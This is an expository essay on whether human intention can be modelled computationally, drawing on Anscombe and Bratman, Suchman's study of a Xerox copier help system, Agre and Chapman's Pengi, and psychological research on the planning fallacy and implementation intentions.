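# Can human intention be modelled computationally?

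## What an intention is, and what it would take to model one

An intention is a commitment to do something or to bring something about. People constantly use the idea to explain what someone did, to decide how much to blame them for it, and to coordinate plans. The modern philosophical debate about intention dates from the 1950s. Computer scientists took up the subject around 1980, when they began to write programs that worked out a speaker's plan from a single remark. They did so because a program that helps someone needs some representation of what that person is trying to do. How good such a representation can get is disputed. Much of the difficulty arises because people often start to act before they know exactly what they want, and change their aims as they learn what is possible.

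The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future (a woman intends to finish a letter by Friday), the intention with which someone acts (she is typing in order to finish the letter) and intentional action (she is typing intentionally). Philosophers disagree about which of these explains the others. The choice of starting point also matters for computing, because a machine that observes people has only their actions as evidence, while one that takes requests mostly receives descriptions of future plans.

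### Intention, prediction and desire

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what separates an expression of intention from an estimate of the future. The same words can express either. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam", an example from the university teaching guide *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, may be making a forecast or announcing a decision. Anscombe located the difference in how the speaker would justify the remark. If the student points to evidence (she has not opened the book), she has made an estimate, but if she gives a reason for acting (failing would get her out of a course that her parents chose), she has expressed an intention. On this account, intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies when it is used to request a reason for acting.

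Anscombe also imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe (Thompson, 1998), explains that when a list and the basket differ, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and it limits what prediction alone can achieve. Suppose the shopper has butter on his list but walks past it. A program that perfectly forecasts his purchases will correctly leave out the butter, whereas one that represents his intention will include it and can remind him.

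Watching more closely does not remove the problem. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man works the handle of a pump and so moves his arm, pumps water, fills a house's supply and poisons the people inside, because the water is poisonous. If he means to poison them, each description in that series gives the intention behind the one before it. A second man might know about the poison but say that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. His arm would move in the same way, and a camera would record the same film. Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional attributes some extra feature to it, such as an inner event. On her view, asking "Why?" reveals an order among true descriptions of what someone is doing, and a modeller who agreed with her would try to represent that order.

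Desire is closer to intention than prediction is, and theorists have often tried to explain intention in terms of desire. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued against this in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). A person can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that they cannot do both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. A person weighs conflicting desires against each other, and forming an intention settles which one to act on. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) develops this point into a general theory that treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which are still incomplete when people adopt them.

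In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman illustrates the parts of the theory with a trip home. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That settles the question of when to fly, so he can stop comparing Sunday with Monday, and his wife can plan to meet him. He still has to decide when to leave the hotel and how to reach the airport, because intending to fly with no way of getting to the plane is incoherent. The intention also rules options out. He is meeting an old friend in the afternoon, so he doesn't consider the afternoon limousine, however comfortable it may be, and weighs only a cab against a bus. His ordinary desires about speed, convenience and cost then help him choose between the options that his earlier decisions left open.

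Such a frame would be useless if he rebuilt it every hour, so people do not normally reconsider an intention without some relevant change, and sometimes not even then. Bratman's example is someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. Had she known, she might have chosen the concert. But thinking it through again takes time and may upset other arrangements, so it can be reasonable to go in even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the concert. If she learns that the theatre has closed, however, she can no longer rationally intend to see the play, since nobody can rationally intend what they believe they cannot do. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, had compared an intention to an interim report, which gives its author no general reason to stick to it once the facts look different. Bratman answers that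 people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their later selves. He adds that people mostly reopen a question, or leave it closed, out of habit and without deliberating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers still hope to reduce intention to desire plus belief about means, rather than treat it as a separate state, and that others hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. If the reduction works, a program might need only two kinds of number, for how much a person wants each outcome and how likely each action is to produce it. Bratman's strongest case against the reduction involves a tie between options. Suppose two people find lunch and dinner equally attractive and have the same beliefs about both, but one of them has decided on dinner. She will now turn down other invitations for the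 evening, and the other will not. A reductionist can reply that deciding gave her a new belief about what she is going to do, but then the model has to include beliefs that rest on a decision and not on evidence.

Bratman's theory has the awkward consequence that people do some things intentionally without intending exactly those things. He describes a player who aims at two targets in two linked video games, one with each hand, knowing that the machines will shut down before both can be hit. She hits one through skill, and surely does so intentionally. Yet she cannot rationally have intended to hit each target, since she knew that she could not hit both. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that this account multiplies intention-like states and breaks up the unity of the concept of intention. If Bratman is right, a program cannot infer from a skilful, deliberate hit that the player intended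 to hit that target.

A plan can exist without an intention. Bratman distinguishes a plan as an abstract structure, roughly a mapping from circumstances to actions, from the state of *having* a plan. A recipe is a plan in the abstract sense, even if nobody ever cooks from it. A list of steps in a computer's memory is also a plan in this sense, and whether it amounts to a commitment depends on how it affects later behaviour.

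### Specifications that someone writes in advance

Much goal-directed software starts from a fixed specification rather than a partial plan. The specification is a complete test of success that someone writes before action begins. It usually takes one of two forms.

A *goal condition* is a statement that is either true or false of any situation, and the program succeeds when the statement becomes true. An example is "the restaurant is holding a table for six at seven o'clock on Saturday."

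A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and an artificial agent tries to make the total of these numbers as large as it can over time. For example, a reward function could give ten points for each guest who comes and subtract one point for every euro of the bill above 300.

The reward function is more flexible because it can rank near misses and trade attendance against cost. But both forms evaluate every outcome, including those nobody considered when writing them, and both treat anything they leave out as irrelevant. The goal condition above does not mention food, so any menu satisfies it. The reward function gives a miserable dinner for six the same score as a happy one at the same price. As they stand, neither form can mark a question as important but still open.

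### Planning a birthday dinner

How much harm this does depends on why a detail is missing. Suppose a man writes to an assistant, human or artificial: "Plan a dinner for my mother's birthday on Saturday." The message leaves out most of the details. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a request like this, as part of a classification for comparing 198 interactive systems. It defines "intent" as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system should bring about.

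He has not said whether the table should be by the window or by the wall, and he does not care. Ram and colleagues call such a detail *underconstrained*, meaning that any reasonable choice would satisfy him. If the assistant asks, he may say "either", or he may pick the window to be polite, and the assistant will then record a preference he does not have. It would do better to choose a table and continue with the booking.

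He has also not said that his sister is allergic to nuts. He knows this but forgot to mention it, so the detail is *underexpressed*. Asking can bring it out because he knew the answer before anyone asked. But he might also know exactly what makes a restaurant his mother's sort of place and be unable to put it into words. Similarly, Ram and colleagues describe a parent who knows what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but cannot state the criteria. In such cases, pictures or examples may bring out what a direct question does not.

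The guest list is *indeterminate*. He has not decided whether to invite only the family or his mother's old colleagues as well, though he is not indifferent, since some versions of the evening would upset him. If the assistant asks, he will probably answer, and he will make up his mind in doing so. His answer may depend on the alternatives in front of him, in which case the assistant has helped to form the answer it records. Ram and colleagues observe that when a user chooses among candidates offered by a system, a different set of candidates would have produced a different intent.

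The questions about the window, the nuts and the colleagues look alike on a screen, so an assistant has little to help it judge what kind of gap it faces. It has to make that judgement before it can know how much weight to give a reply. Ram and colleagues classify what each system's design presupposes about its users, because a description of a system does not reveal what was in the users' minds. There is also some reason to think the boundary between the unstated and the unsettled is blurred. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 finding by Bond and colleagues that people often omitted objectives they later recognised as important. They may have held those objectives all along or acquired them on seeing them written down, and the recognition would look the same in either case.

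Ram and colleagues trace both the window table and the guest list to what Bratman said about partial plans, since the man can be fully committed to giving a dinner while both remain open. A fixed specification can safely omit the table, because an omission means indifference and he is indifferent. Omitting the allergy is dangerous, but a careful author can prevent that by asking him before writing. Asking first doesn't solve the problem of the guest list, because he hasn't decided whom to invite and so no list would be correct yet. The author could wait for him to decide, but he may decide only on hearing that the back room seats twelve, which the assistant will discover while making arrangements.

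A further difficulty is distinguishing what a person has committed to from what he only wants. If the man adds "maybe somewhere by the river", he has expressed a desire, which the assistant may weigh against price or drop. "On Saturday" is a commitment, because he has settled on the day and his relatives are buying train tickets. An assistant that gives the two phrases equal weight may move the dinner to Sunday to get a table by the river.

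### What "modelling intention" can mean

Researchers use the phrase "modelling intention" for at least three jobs, and evidence about one can easily pass for evidence about another.

*Recognition* means working out what a person intends from what they say or do. For example, a program might detect that the man is comparing restaurants near his mother's flat and infer that he is planning a birthday dinner. Its output is a claim about him that can be true or false.

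*Representation* means holding a person's intention in a form that a machine can act on. The birthday request might become a record in which the date is firm, the river is optional and the guest list is still open. The record is good if the machine can use it to act sensibly when something changes, such as the restaurant cancelling. A system could recognise intentions perfectly and still lack such a record, because the label "birthday dinner" is not enough to work out how to respond to a cancellation.

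Building an agent with intentions of its own is a different task. A person who acts on her own intention both has it and carries it out. Ram and colleagues point out that a machine acting for a user splits these roles, and they limit their review to systems in which the user has the intent and the system acts on it. An agent with its own intentions would have to settle questions, keep them settled and search for means, roughly as Bratman describes. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), an early attempt, outlines a design for an artificial agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it does. Two years later, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formally defined intention as a goal that an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved, unachievable or no longer relevant. Such an agent might keep to a plan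 that nobody wanted, so building one doesn't guarantee that it can recognise what people intend.

Intention recognition is difficult to score. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone fixes the relevant one beforehand, almost any bad result can count afterwards as unintended. He proposes judging a system against intentions or other targets fixed in advance. This is sensible for the nut allergy but much harder to apply to the guest list, where an accurate record made in advance would show only that the man had not decided. A recogniser that confidently predicted "family only" would have been wrong at the time, even if he later settled on that.

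### A strong claim and a weaker one

Writers often conflate two claims about human intention. The stronger is that no computational model of it is possible, and the weaker is that no specification fixed in advance adequately captures what a person intends.

Taken literally, the weaker claim is false, since a fixed test works for "wake me at seven". Großmann argues that human intentions and values supply no unique and static target, but accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The claim is worth discussing for pursuits in which the person's aims develop along the way, as with the guest list. For these, a specification such as "bring about whatever he turns out to approve of" is not a complete test in the relevant sense, because nobody can apply it until he has formed a view. It only specifies where the program should look for a test later.

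Even if the weaker claim is true in that form, the strong claim does not follow, because a fixed specification is only one kind of computational model. A program can also hold a partial description of what somebody wants, mark some entries as firm and others as guesses, and revise them as the person reacts. Molinaro and colleagues propose roughly this kind of record for office work. It would link small tasks to larger purposes, separate goals the person has endorsed from goals the system has inferred, and change continuously. This is only a proposal, with open problems over inference and privacy, so it is not evidence that such a record would be adequate. But the record would be a computational model without being a fixed specification, which is enough for the logical point.

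A defender of the strong claim may answer that any program is written in advance, so one that revises goals is just a longer fixed specification. This seems to confuse the rule for revising a description of someone's aims with the aims themselves. A programmer can fix the rule in advance, but the aims depend on what the person later does and says. Similarly, instructions for taking dictation can be complete before anyone speaks, yet they do not determine what the letter will say.

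The reply leaves open whether any such rule would be good enough. The strong claim follows from the weaker one only with a further premise. One possibility is that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to a person, and that no rule for revision could work without such a list. That would be a problem for recognising and representing intentions. Another is that a commitment requires having something at stake, and that programs have nothing at stake. That would count only against the claim that programs could have intentions of their own.

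## A photocopier that tried to infer its users' plans

In the early 1980s, Xerox advertised a large new photocopier by promising that users only had to press a green start button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. Researchers at the company's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) responded by attaching a computerised help system to the copier, which was meant to recognise what a user was doing and show the right instruction at the right moment. Lucy Suchman, then a doctoral student in anthropology working at PARC, filmed people trying to use it. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she used the recordings to argue against the theory of action on which her colleagues had based the system.

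Suchman had already filmed people at PARC using the copier without the help system. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), the second edition of her book, she recalls that these scientists and engineers struggled too, so a general lack of technical skill could not explain the complaints. She concluded that people have to work out what the parts and instructions of any unfamiliar machine mean, and that no improvement in the instructions would remove that work. Her colleagues hoped that a program could do much of it for users.

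### Plans as programs

The theory's best-known source is *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They defined a plan as a hierarchical process that controls the order in which an organism performs a series of operations, and they compared it to a computer program. Their basic unit is a loop. For example, someone hammering a nail checks whether its head is flush with the wood, strikes it if not, and repeats until it is. Larger plans contain smaller loops, so "hang the picture" might contain "drive in the nail". On this theory, an intention is the unfinished part of a plan that someone has begun to carry out.

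If that is right, intentions are fairly easy to model. A program that has the right plan and tracks how far a person has got in it can identify what she intends to do next. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) trace the word "execution" in artificial intelligence research to Miller, Galanter and Pribram's book. They suspect the word made the theory attractive, because executing an order leaves little room for interpretation.

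The help system applied the theory to copying. A user first answered questions on a screen, such as whether her original was bound and how many copies she wanted. The program used her answers to select a plan that its designers had written, then displayed the plan as a series of instructions. The designers assumed that a user who followed the instructions was also following the plan, so the program could interpret whatever she did next as a step in it.

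The program tracked her progress using her selections on the screen and sensors that registered when she opened or closed certain covers or put paper in certain trays. It couldn't detect what she said or looked at, what was on the pages, or even whether there was a document on the glass. The designers partly compensated for this by enforcing the order of some actions, so that the program could treat a closed cover as a sign that she had put the document in place.

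After each change, the program compared the copier's state with the plan, starting from the last step. For a bound document, the last step was to finish printing, which required the user to press Start. Before the user could press it, the document cover had to be shut and the document handler, which feeds loose pages, had to be up. The program used each requirement to find the step that would satisfy it. If the cover was open, for example, the program displayed the instruction for placing the document and closing the cover.

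Because the program worked backwards, users didn't have to repeat steps they had already completed. Two users found that their original was larger than standard paper, so they asked for a reduction and began again. The document was still in place under a closed cover, so the program went straight to the instruction to press Start. The program had no record of their first attempt, although it appeared to have taken it into account.

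### Two jobs that went wrong

Suchman gave first-time users jobs that she knew caused trouble and left them alone with the machine. Some of the users were eminent computer scientists. She encouraged them to work in pairs because partners tell each other what they think is happening, so the researcher doesn't need to ask.

Suchman transcribed the videos in four columns. The middle two contained the users' actions that the machine could register and the machine's responses that the users could see, which was all that the two sides had in common. The far left column contained everything else that the users said and did, and the far right contained the designers' reason for each response. By reading across a row, she could find where the users' understanding of the job differed from the designers'. The transcripts explain how breakdowns happened, but Suchman did not measure how often each kind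 occurred or compare the system with a different one.

In one recording, two users wanted four copies of an unbound three-page document. The instruction was to put all the pages in the document handler, but they put in only the first, probably because earlier copiers took one page at a time. A sensor detected paper in the handler, which satisfied the plan, so the program displayed the instruction to press Start. The copier then made four copies of page one.

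"So it made four of the first?" one of the users asked, looking at the screen. Anyone who knew the copier would have recognised her mistake from the question, but the program had no access to it. Its message that the copies were ready fitted her understanding as well as the designers'. She replaced page one with page two, expecting to repeat the process. The program was still finishing the first job, which required an empty handler, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she had already done this when she took out page one. She was now waiting for the machine to copy page two, and the program could not continue until she removed that page.

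Another pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make these only from loose pages, so they first had to copy the bound pages one by one to produce a loose master. They then made the two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order. They decided to try again from the master and left the job description unchanged, because they were still making two-sided copies of a bound document. The program therefore returned to the instructions for copying from a bound original.

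The users expected the system to move on once it "realized" that they had done that part. When nothing happened, they opened and closed the attachment for bound documents, hoping that the program would register the step as complete. Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had also opened and closed the document cover inside. Finally, they went back to the question "Is it bound?" and changed their answer to no. Their first answer was still true of the whole job, but not of the part they were doing at the time. According to Suchman, any statement of what someone intends belongs to larger purposes and contains smaller ones, and the program could not determine which of these the answer was about.

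Such errors were harder to notice because users, following a habit from conversation, took a new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last thing correctly. Several were told to close the cover inside the attachment but closed the whole attachment instead. This returned the copier to an earlier state, so the program displayed the previous instruction again, and some users read it as the next one. Suchman connects this with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in them, and when two answers conflicted they supposed that the counsellor had changed his mind. A user's feeling that a system understands her is therefore weak evidence that it has recognised her intention.

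### Plans as resources

Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources when they act, and that plans do not determine what they do. She compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. Likewise, an instruction to slide the document cover to the left leaves the user to find the cover and recognise when she has moved it far enough. The designers could write a longer instruction, but she would still have to connect it with the machine in front of her, and nobody can list beforehand all the circumstances in which someone will read it. Suchman therefore thought that the vagueness of ordinary plans was useful, and that researchers were mistaken to treat it as a defect to repair.

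She makes a similar point about Anscombe's shopper and his list. The list specifies what he should have bought by the end, but not how he shops, including how he chooses a route through the aisles and decides between brands. An observer who wrote down only the purchases would produce another list, and might wrongly infer that the shopping itself was structured like that list.

Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the book version of the report, opens with Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two ways of navigating. European navigators chart a course and relate every move to it, while the navigators of Truk, in the Pacific, sail without one. Gladwin wrote that the Trukese navigators do no planning, unless the intention to reach a particular island counts as a plan. This exception seems important because a navigator with no course can still be committed to reaching an island. Similarly,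 the pair with the bound document kept the same aim through several failures while they changed how they pursued it. Suchman's evidence therefore counts against the theory that an intention is the remainder of a program, but it is little evidence against Bratman's view that intentions are partial plans.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who sat on Suchman's doctoral committee, had made a related argument about relevance in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Which facts matter depends on what someone is trying to do, and in what situation. For example, a grey smudge on a copy matters to a woman who is sending a contract to a court, but hardly at all if she is checking that the machine works. A programmer could write a rule about smudges, but the rule would have exceptions, and deciding whether an exception applies is another judgement about relevance. Dreyfus argued that adding rules for applying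 the rules doesn't solve the problem, because those rules need further rules in turn. He thought people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation in which some things stand out as important.

The argument is strongest against programs whose designers try to write out everything relevant. It is less clearly effective against programs that learn from examples. Such programs might respond to the relevant features without consulting rules about them, as people apparently do.

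### A game player with no stored plan

Philip Agre and David Chapman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to turn this criticism into an alternative way of building programs. They proposed that using a plan is more like following spoken directions than like running a program. In their example, three people who did not know the area each walked about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station, and all found it with a single sentence of directions. The directions included crossing Essex Street, although no sign near the crossing gave its name, and going "left up the hill", which was clear enough because walkers could see only one hill from that spot. They omitted a fence that people had to walk round. The example illustrates how much a speaker can leave out when the listener will be able to see the surroundings, although three successful walkers are not enough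 to establish a theory.

Agre and Chapman also filmed people playing video games together. One player warned the other not to go below an imaginary line on the screen, because monsters would then stream round the edge of a wall and attack. Later, everyone went below the line. Nobody had cancelled the instruction, but they all understood that it was time to go after the monsters. A program that stored the warning as a permanent condition would have stayed above the line.

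By then the two researchers had built Pengi, a program that played an arcade game called Pengo. The player controls a penguin that kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. If no cube is in line with the bee, the penguin may be able to kick one into line by stopping it against another cube, and then kick it again at the bee. A conventional planner would store this as four steps (go to the cube, kick it, go round to another side, kick it at the bee) and check repeatedly that nothing had upset the arrangement.

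Pengi stored no steps. Its visual system searched the screen for certain arrangements of objects, and fixed circuitry connected them to moves. When there was a cube that would stop in the right place if kicked, Pengi went and kicked it. The cube was then in line with the bee, and this new arrangement prompted the second kick. A conventional program would have made the second kick because it had reached step four. Pengi also had no permanent names for the bees. It used categories such as "the bee I am chasing", which could refer to different bees at different times.

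Agre and Chapman had completed only part of the circuitry, and they report that Pengi played "a pretty decent game", although it did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it to handle. They accepted that a harder game might require a plan, which Pengi would use as it might use advice. The program is good evidence that organised, goal-directed behaviour does not require a stored plan. But it is missing an important part of intention, because its designers chose its goals and the first kick did not commit it to the second. If the arrangement on the screen changed between kicks, the first kick gave it no reason to finish what it had started.

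### Vera and Simon's reply

In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, responded to this work in "Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation". They argued that the situated behaviour Suchman and others described is itself a kind of symbol processing. For them, a symbol is a pattern inside a system that stands for something, and a system can use symbols without a complete plan or a model of its whole surroundings. Someone who reacts from moment to moment still has to take in information, represent some of it and select an action. Even Pengi used symbols in this sense, since "the bee I am chasing" stands for a bee and helps to determine the next move. On this view, research on situated action gives programmers a reason to improve perception and make plans more flexible, but not to give up on symbolic models.

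This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Pengi shows that people aren't symbol processors, but it depends on a very broad definition of a symbol. Under that definition, most programs process symbols, including the help system, so a designer who learns that some behaviour is symbolic still knows little about which program would understand a confused user.

Suchman answered in the same journal and drew on the exchange when she restated her position in the second edition of the book. There she says the basic problem is that instructions and other prescriptions presuppose actions they cannot fully specify. Even if the users' brains process symbols, we still need to explain how the users got from the words "document cover" to the right piece of the machine. Vera and Simon could reply that finding the right piece is a symbolic process too. They may be right, but someone would have to build a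 program that can do it to establish that.

### How far the copier case reaches

Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls Suchman's book a landmark in the history of principled challenges to cognitive science and "strong" AI. The recordings alone support a more modest claim. Both breakdowns described above would be easy to repair. The program could have checked whether the handler held more than one page, and it could have recorded that the users had already made their master copy. Suchman concedes in a footnote that the first test is easy to imagine, but she replies that an observer learns about the mistake from what the users say, and that a test is a substitute for listening to them. Designers would need another substitute for each misunderstanding, including those they had not foreseen.

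This is a convincing objection to systems that depend on a list of foreseen mistakes. The copier was also an unusually favourable setting for such a system, because its functions limited what people could be trying to do with it and the designers could specify what counted as completing each step. If a plan written in advance could mislead the program even there, the program would probably do worse with something like the birthday dinner, where hardly anything is specified.

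Suchman's study leaves open whether a different program could have recognised what the users were doing. She recognised it by listening to them and watching them, and she had no complete list of circumstances either. The help system had no access to most of this evidence, but cameras and speech recognition could now supply much of it. Extending the result to every computational model would require showing that a program with the same evidence still could not use it as she did, which her study did not test.

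In the second edition, Suchman maintains that her analysis applies equally to later conversational interfaces, because users and machines still have such unequal access to the situation. Better sensing should reduce that inequality, but her point about prescriptions would still hold, because no sensor would make an instruction complete. This incompleteness limits what designers can write down beforehand. A study of this help system could not settle whether it also limits what a program can work out on the spot.

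The copier's users were also an easier case than many people who need help, because they mostly knew what they wanted. They misunderstood the machine, and the program misidentified what they were doing, but everyone in these recordings had already decided to make copies and what to copy.

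## Students who predicted when they would finish their theses

Even people who know what they want may get a result that differs from their plan. Psychologists have studied this by asking people when they will finish something and then checking when they do. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, began with 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, who were in the last semester of a course that required an honours thesis. The thesis mattered to them and they were close to finishing it, so they should have been in a good position to predict when they would be done.

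An interviewer telephoned the students and asked them to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit their theses. The interviewer also asked when they would finish if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator later recorded the date each thesis arrived, so the results did not depend on anyone's memory.

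On average, the students predicted that they would need 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Only 29.7% of the students finished by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction. Their best-case predictions averaged 27.4 days, and 10.8% of the students met theirs. Their worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and only 48.7% met those.

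The predictions had a correlation of .77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer than the others usually did. Asking for the worst case made the predictions less optimistic but no more accurate. The worst-case dates were wrong by an average of 23.2 days, whether too early or too late, compared with 22.6 days for the ordinary predictions. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of the optimists.

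In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. *Backward planning*, a later study, points out that the fallacy requires both underestimating a task and realising that similar tasks have taken longer. The thesis dates establish only the first. For evidence of the second, Buehler and colleagues had a separate classroom survey, in which students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected.

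### Picturing the plan

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people predict how long a task will take by imagining how they will do it, when they could instead ask how long similar tasks took. A student might imagine analysing her data this week, writing the discussion next week and printing the thesis that Friday. Each step is plausible, so the date seems plausible too. She leaves no time for a broken printer or a sick supervisor, because she has no reason to expect either in particular.

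Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. In the 67 audible recordings, on average, 71% of a student's remarks described plans for the assignment, 3% mentioned possible problems and 7% mentioned past experience. This fits the explanation, but the students who finished on time had not talked about the past significantly more than the others. The students also rarely mentioned their deadlines, even though their predictions closely followed them, so their remarks can't have been a full account of how they reached a date.

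Buehler and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The computer secretly recorded when they finished. Students who only made a prediction expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, but they were still too optimistic (5.3 days against 6.3). The bias disappeared only in a group who also had to describe a plausible way they might finish the tutorial at their usual time, and who predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Buehler and colleagues concede that imagining any less optimistic scenario might have had the same effect, whether or not it drew on the past. Individual predictions were still wrong by about two days in every group.

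The students seem to have believed their predictions, rather than reporting hopes or trying to impress the researchers. In another of the studies, Buehler and colleagues told some students that they would check the accuracy of the predictions, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. The students were also 74% certain, on average, that they would finish their academic projects by the predicted time, but they finished 37% of them by then.

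It is less clear what they were wrong about. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier et al., 2008) distinguishes biased beliefs about how long a task takes from distorted effort, such as leaving most of the work to the end. A student who finishes a one-hour tutorial a day late was probably wrong about when she would start, rather than how much work it involved. Students whose academic projects had external deadlines, on average 12.9 days away, expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Their finishing times depended much more on the deadlines than their predictions did. Predicting when one will finish a task therefore involves predicting one's own conduct, and these studies don't cleanly separate misjudging the work from failing to get on with it.

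### How far intentions change behaviour

Other psychologists have measured how strongly intentions are correlated with behaviour. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of .53, which means differences in intention account for 28% of the variation in what people do. But this may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. For example, people who already run every week tend to intend to run, so their habit may explain both the intention and the running.

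*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their later behaviour with that of a control group. The treatments had an average effect of *d* = 0.66 on intentions and *d* = 0.36 on behaviour, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group. The figure for behaviour is about 64%, and a treatment with no effect would give 50%.

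Intentions do seem to matter, but a fairly large change in intention produced a smaller change in behaviour. Even that change may not be entirely due to intentions, because a treatment that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how to do it.

People fall short of their intentions partly because they forget, get distracted or miss the moment to act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that they can reduce this shortfall by making if-then plans, which he called implementation intentions. The intention to finish a thesis names only an outcome, so a student might add a plan that links a situation to an action: "If I have finished breakfast on a weekday, then I will open my results chapter." *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) describes two processes that laboratory experiments support. The plan makes the situation easier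 to notice, and it ties the action to that situation so closely that the person can start without deliberating again.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found an impressive average effect of *d* = 0.65 on achieving goals across 94 tests. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, later analysed 642 tests and found smaller effects for some kinds of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form and when people had rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a summary of this research, gives the larger analysis's average as 0.36 for all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour. One correction for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments reduced the overall figure to 0.15, but Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean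 Closer to the Truth* argues that this correction can shrink real effects too far. A small average benefit seems likely, but I wouldn't put much weight on any exact figure.

The benefit also varies a great deal between settings. The Behavioral Scientist describes a trial at an English medical practice with women who were already keen to attend cervical screening. Of those who planned when, where and how to book an appointment, 92% attended, compared with 69% of the others. In a trial with 287,228 registered voters in Pennsylvania, turnout was 43.8% among those assigned a call about their voting plans and 42.9% among those not assigned one, although the callers never reached many of the people on their list.

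### One late thesis, four explanations

Prestwich et al. (2015) describe analysing the gap between intention and behaviour by sorting people according to whether they intended to act and whether they acted. This is useful for counting, but it groups together everyone who intended to do something and did not do it. Suppose a student says on 1 March that she will submit her thesis on 4 April, and she submits it on 25 April. Her dates are close to the averages in the Waterloo study, and at least four different histories could have led to them.

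She may have failed to carry out her plan. She meant to write every morning, which would have been enough to finish on time, but on many mornings she answered messages until lunch. She never stopped intending to submit on 4 April, and each evening she was annoyed with herself. An if-then plan might have helped her.

Or she wrote every morning as planned, but her forecast was wrong because she had allowed two weeks for an analysis that took five. A reminder would not have helped, though a friend who had done a similar analysis could have warned her.

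She may also have changed her mind. Suppose that in mid-March her supervisor pointed out that a second experiment would make the thesis much stronger, and she decided it was worth three more weeks. She then intended to submit on 25 April, and did. An observer who compared that date with her first answer would count a failure, even though she had a good reason to change her plan. Anyone who designs an artificial agent has to decide which reasons like this should make it drop an intention.

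Finally, her goal may not have been definite on 1 March. In that case, she was committed to writing a thesis but hadn't decided whether one experiment would be enough. She said 4 April because the interviewer wanted a date, and she worked out what would count as a finished thesis while she was writing it. This can look just like a change of mind, since she ends up running a second experiment either way. But to change her mind, she would have to have already decided on 1 March that one experiment was enough.

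Real delays often combine these histories. For example, a student's analysis may overrun, so she works less carefully and then decides that finishing in April was never important. Researchers cannot separate these histories using the Waterloo records, because the records contain predictions and submission dates but not what each student was trying to produce along the way.

Asking her afterwards would help, but we should treat her answer with some caution. Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain why they had once finished late, and why a friend had. Independent raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to the project than those they gave for the friend's. The students may have been excusing themselves. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that the students may also have picked occasions that really were unusual.

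### Aim, belief and execution

A program given only the submission date cannot determine whether the student aimed for 4 April and took three weeks longer than she expected, or aimed for 25 April from the beginning. If the program is designed on the assumption that people intend whatever they bring about, it will infer that she aimed for 25 April, even if she spent those three weeks wishing that she had finished.

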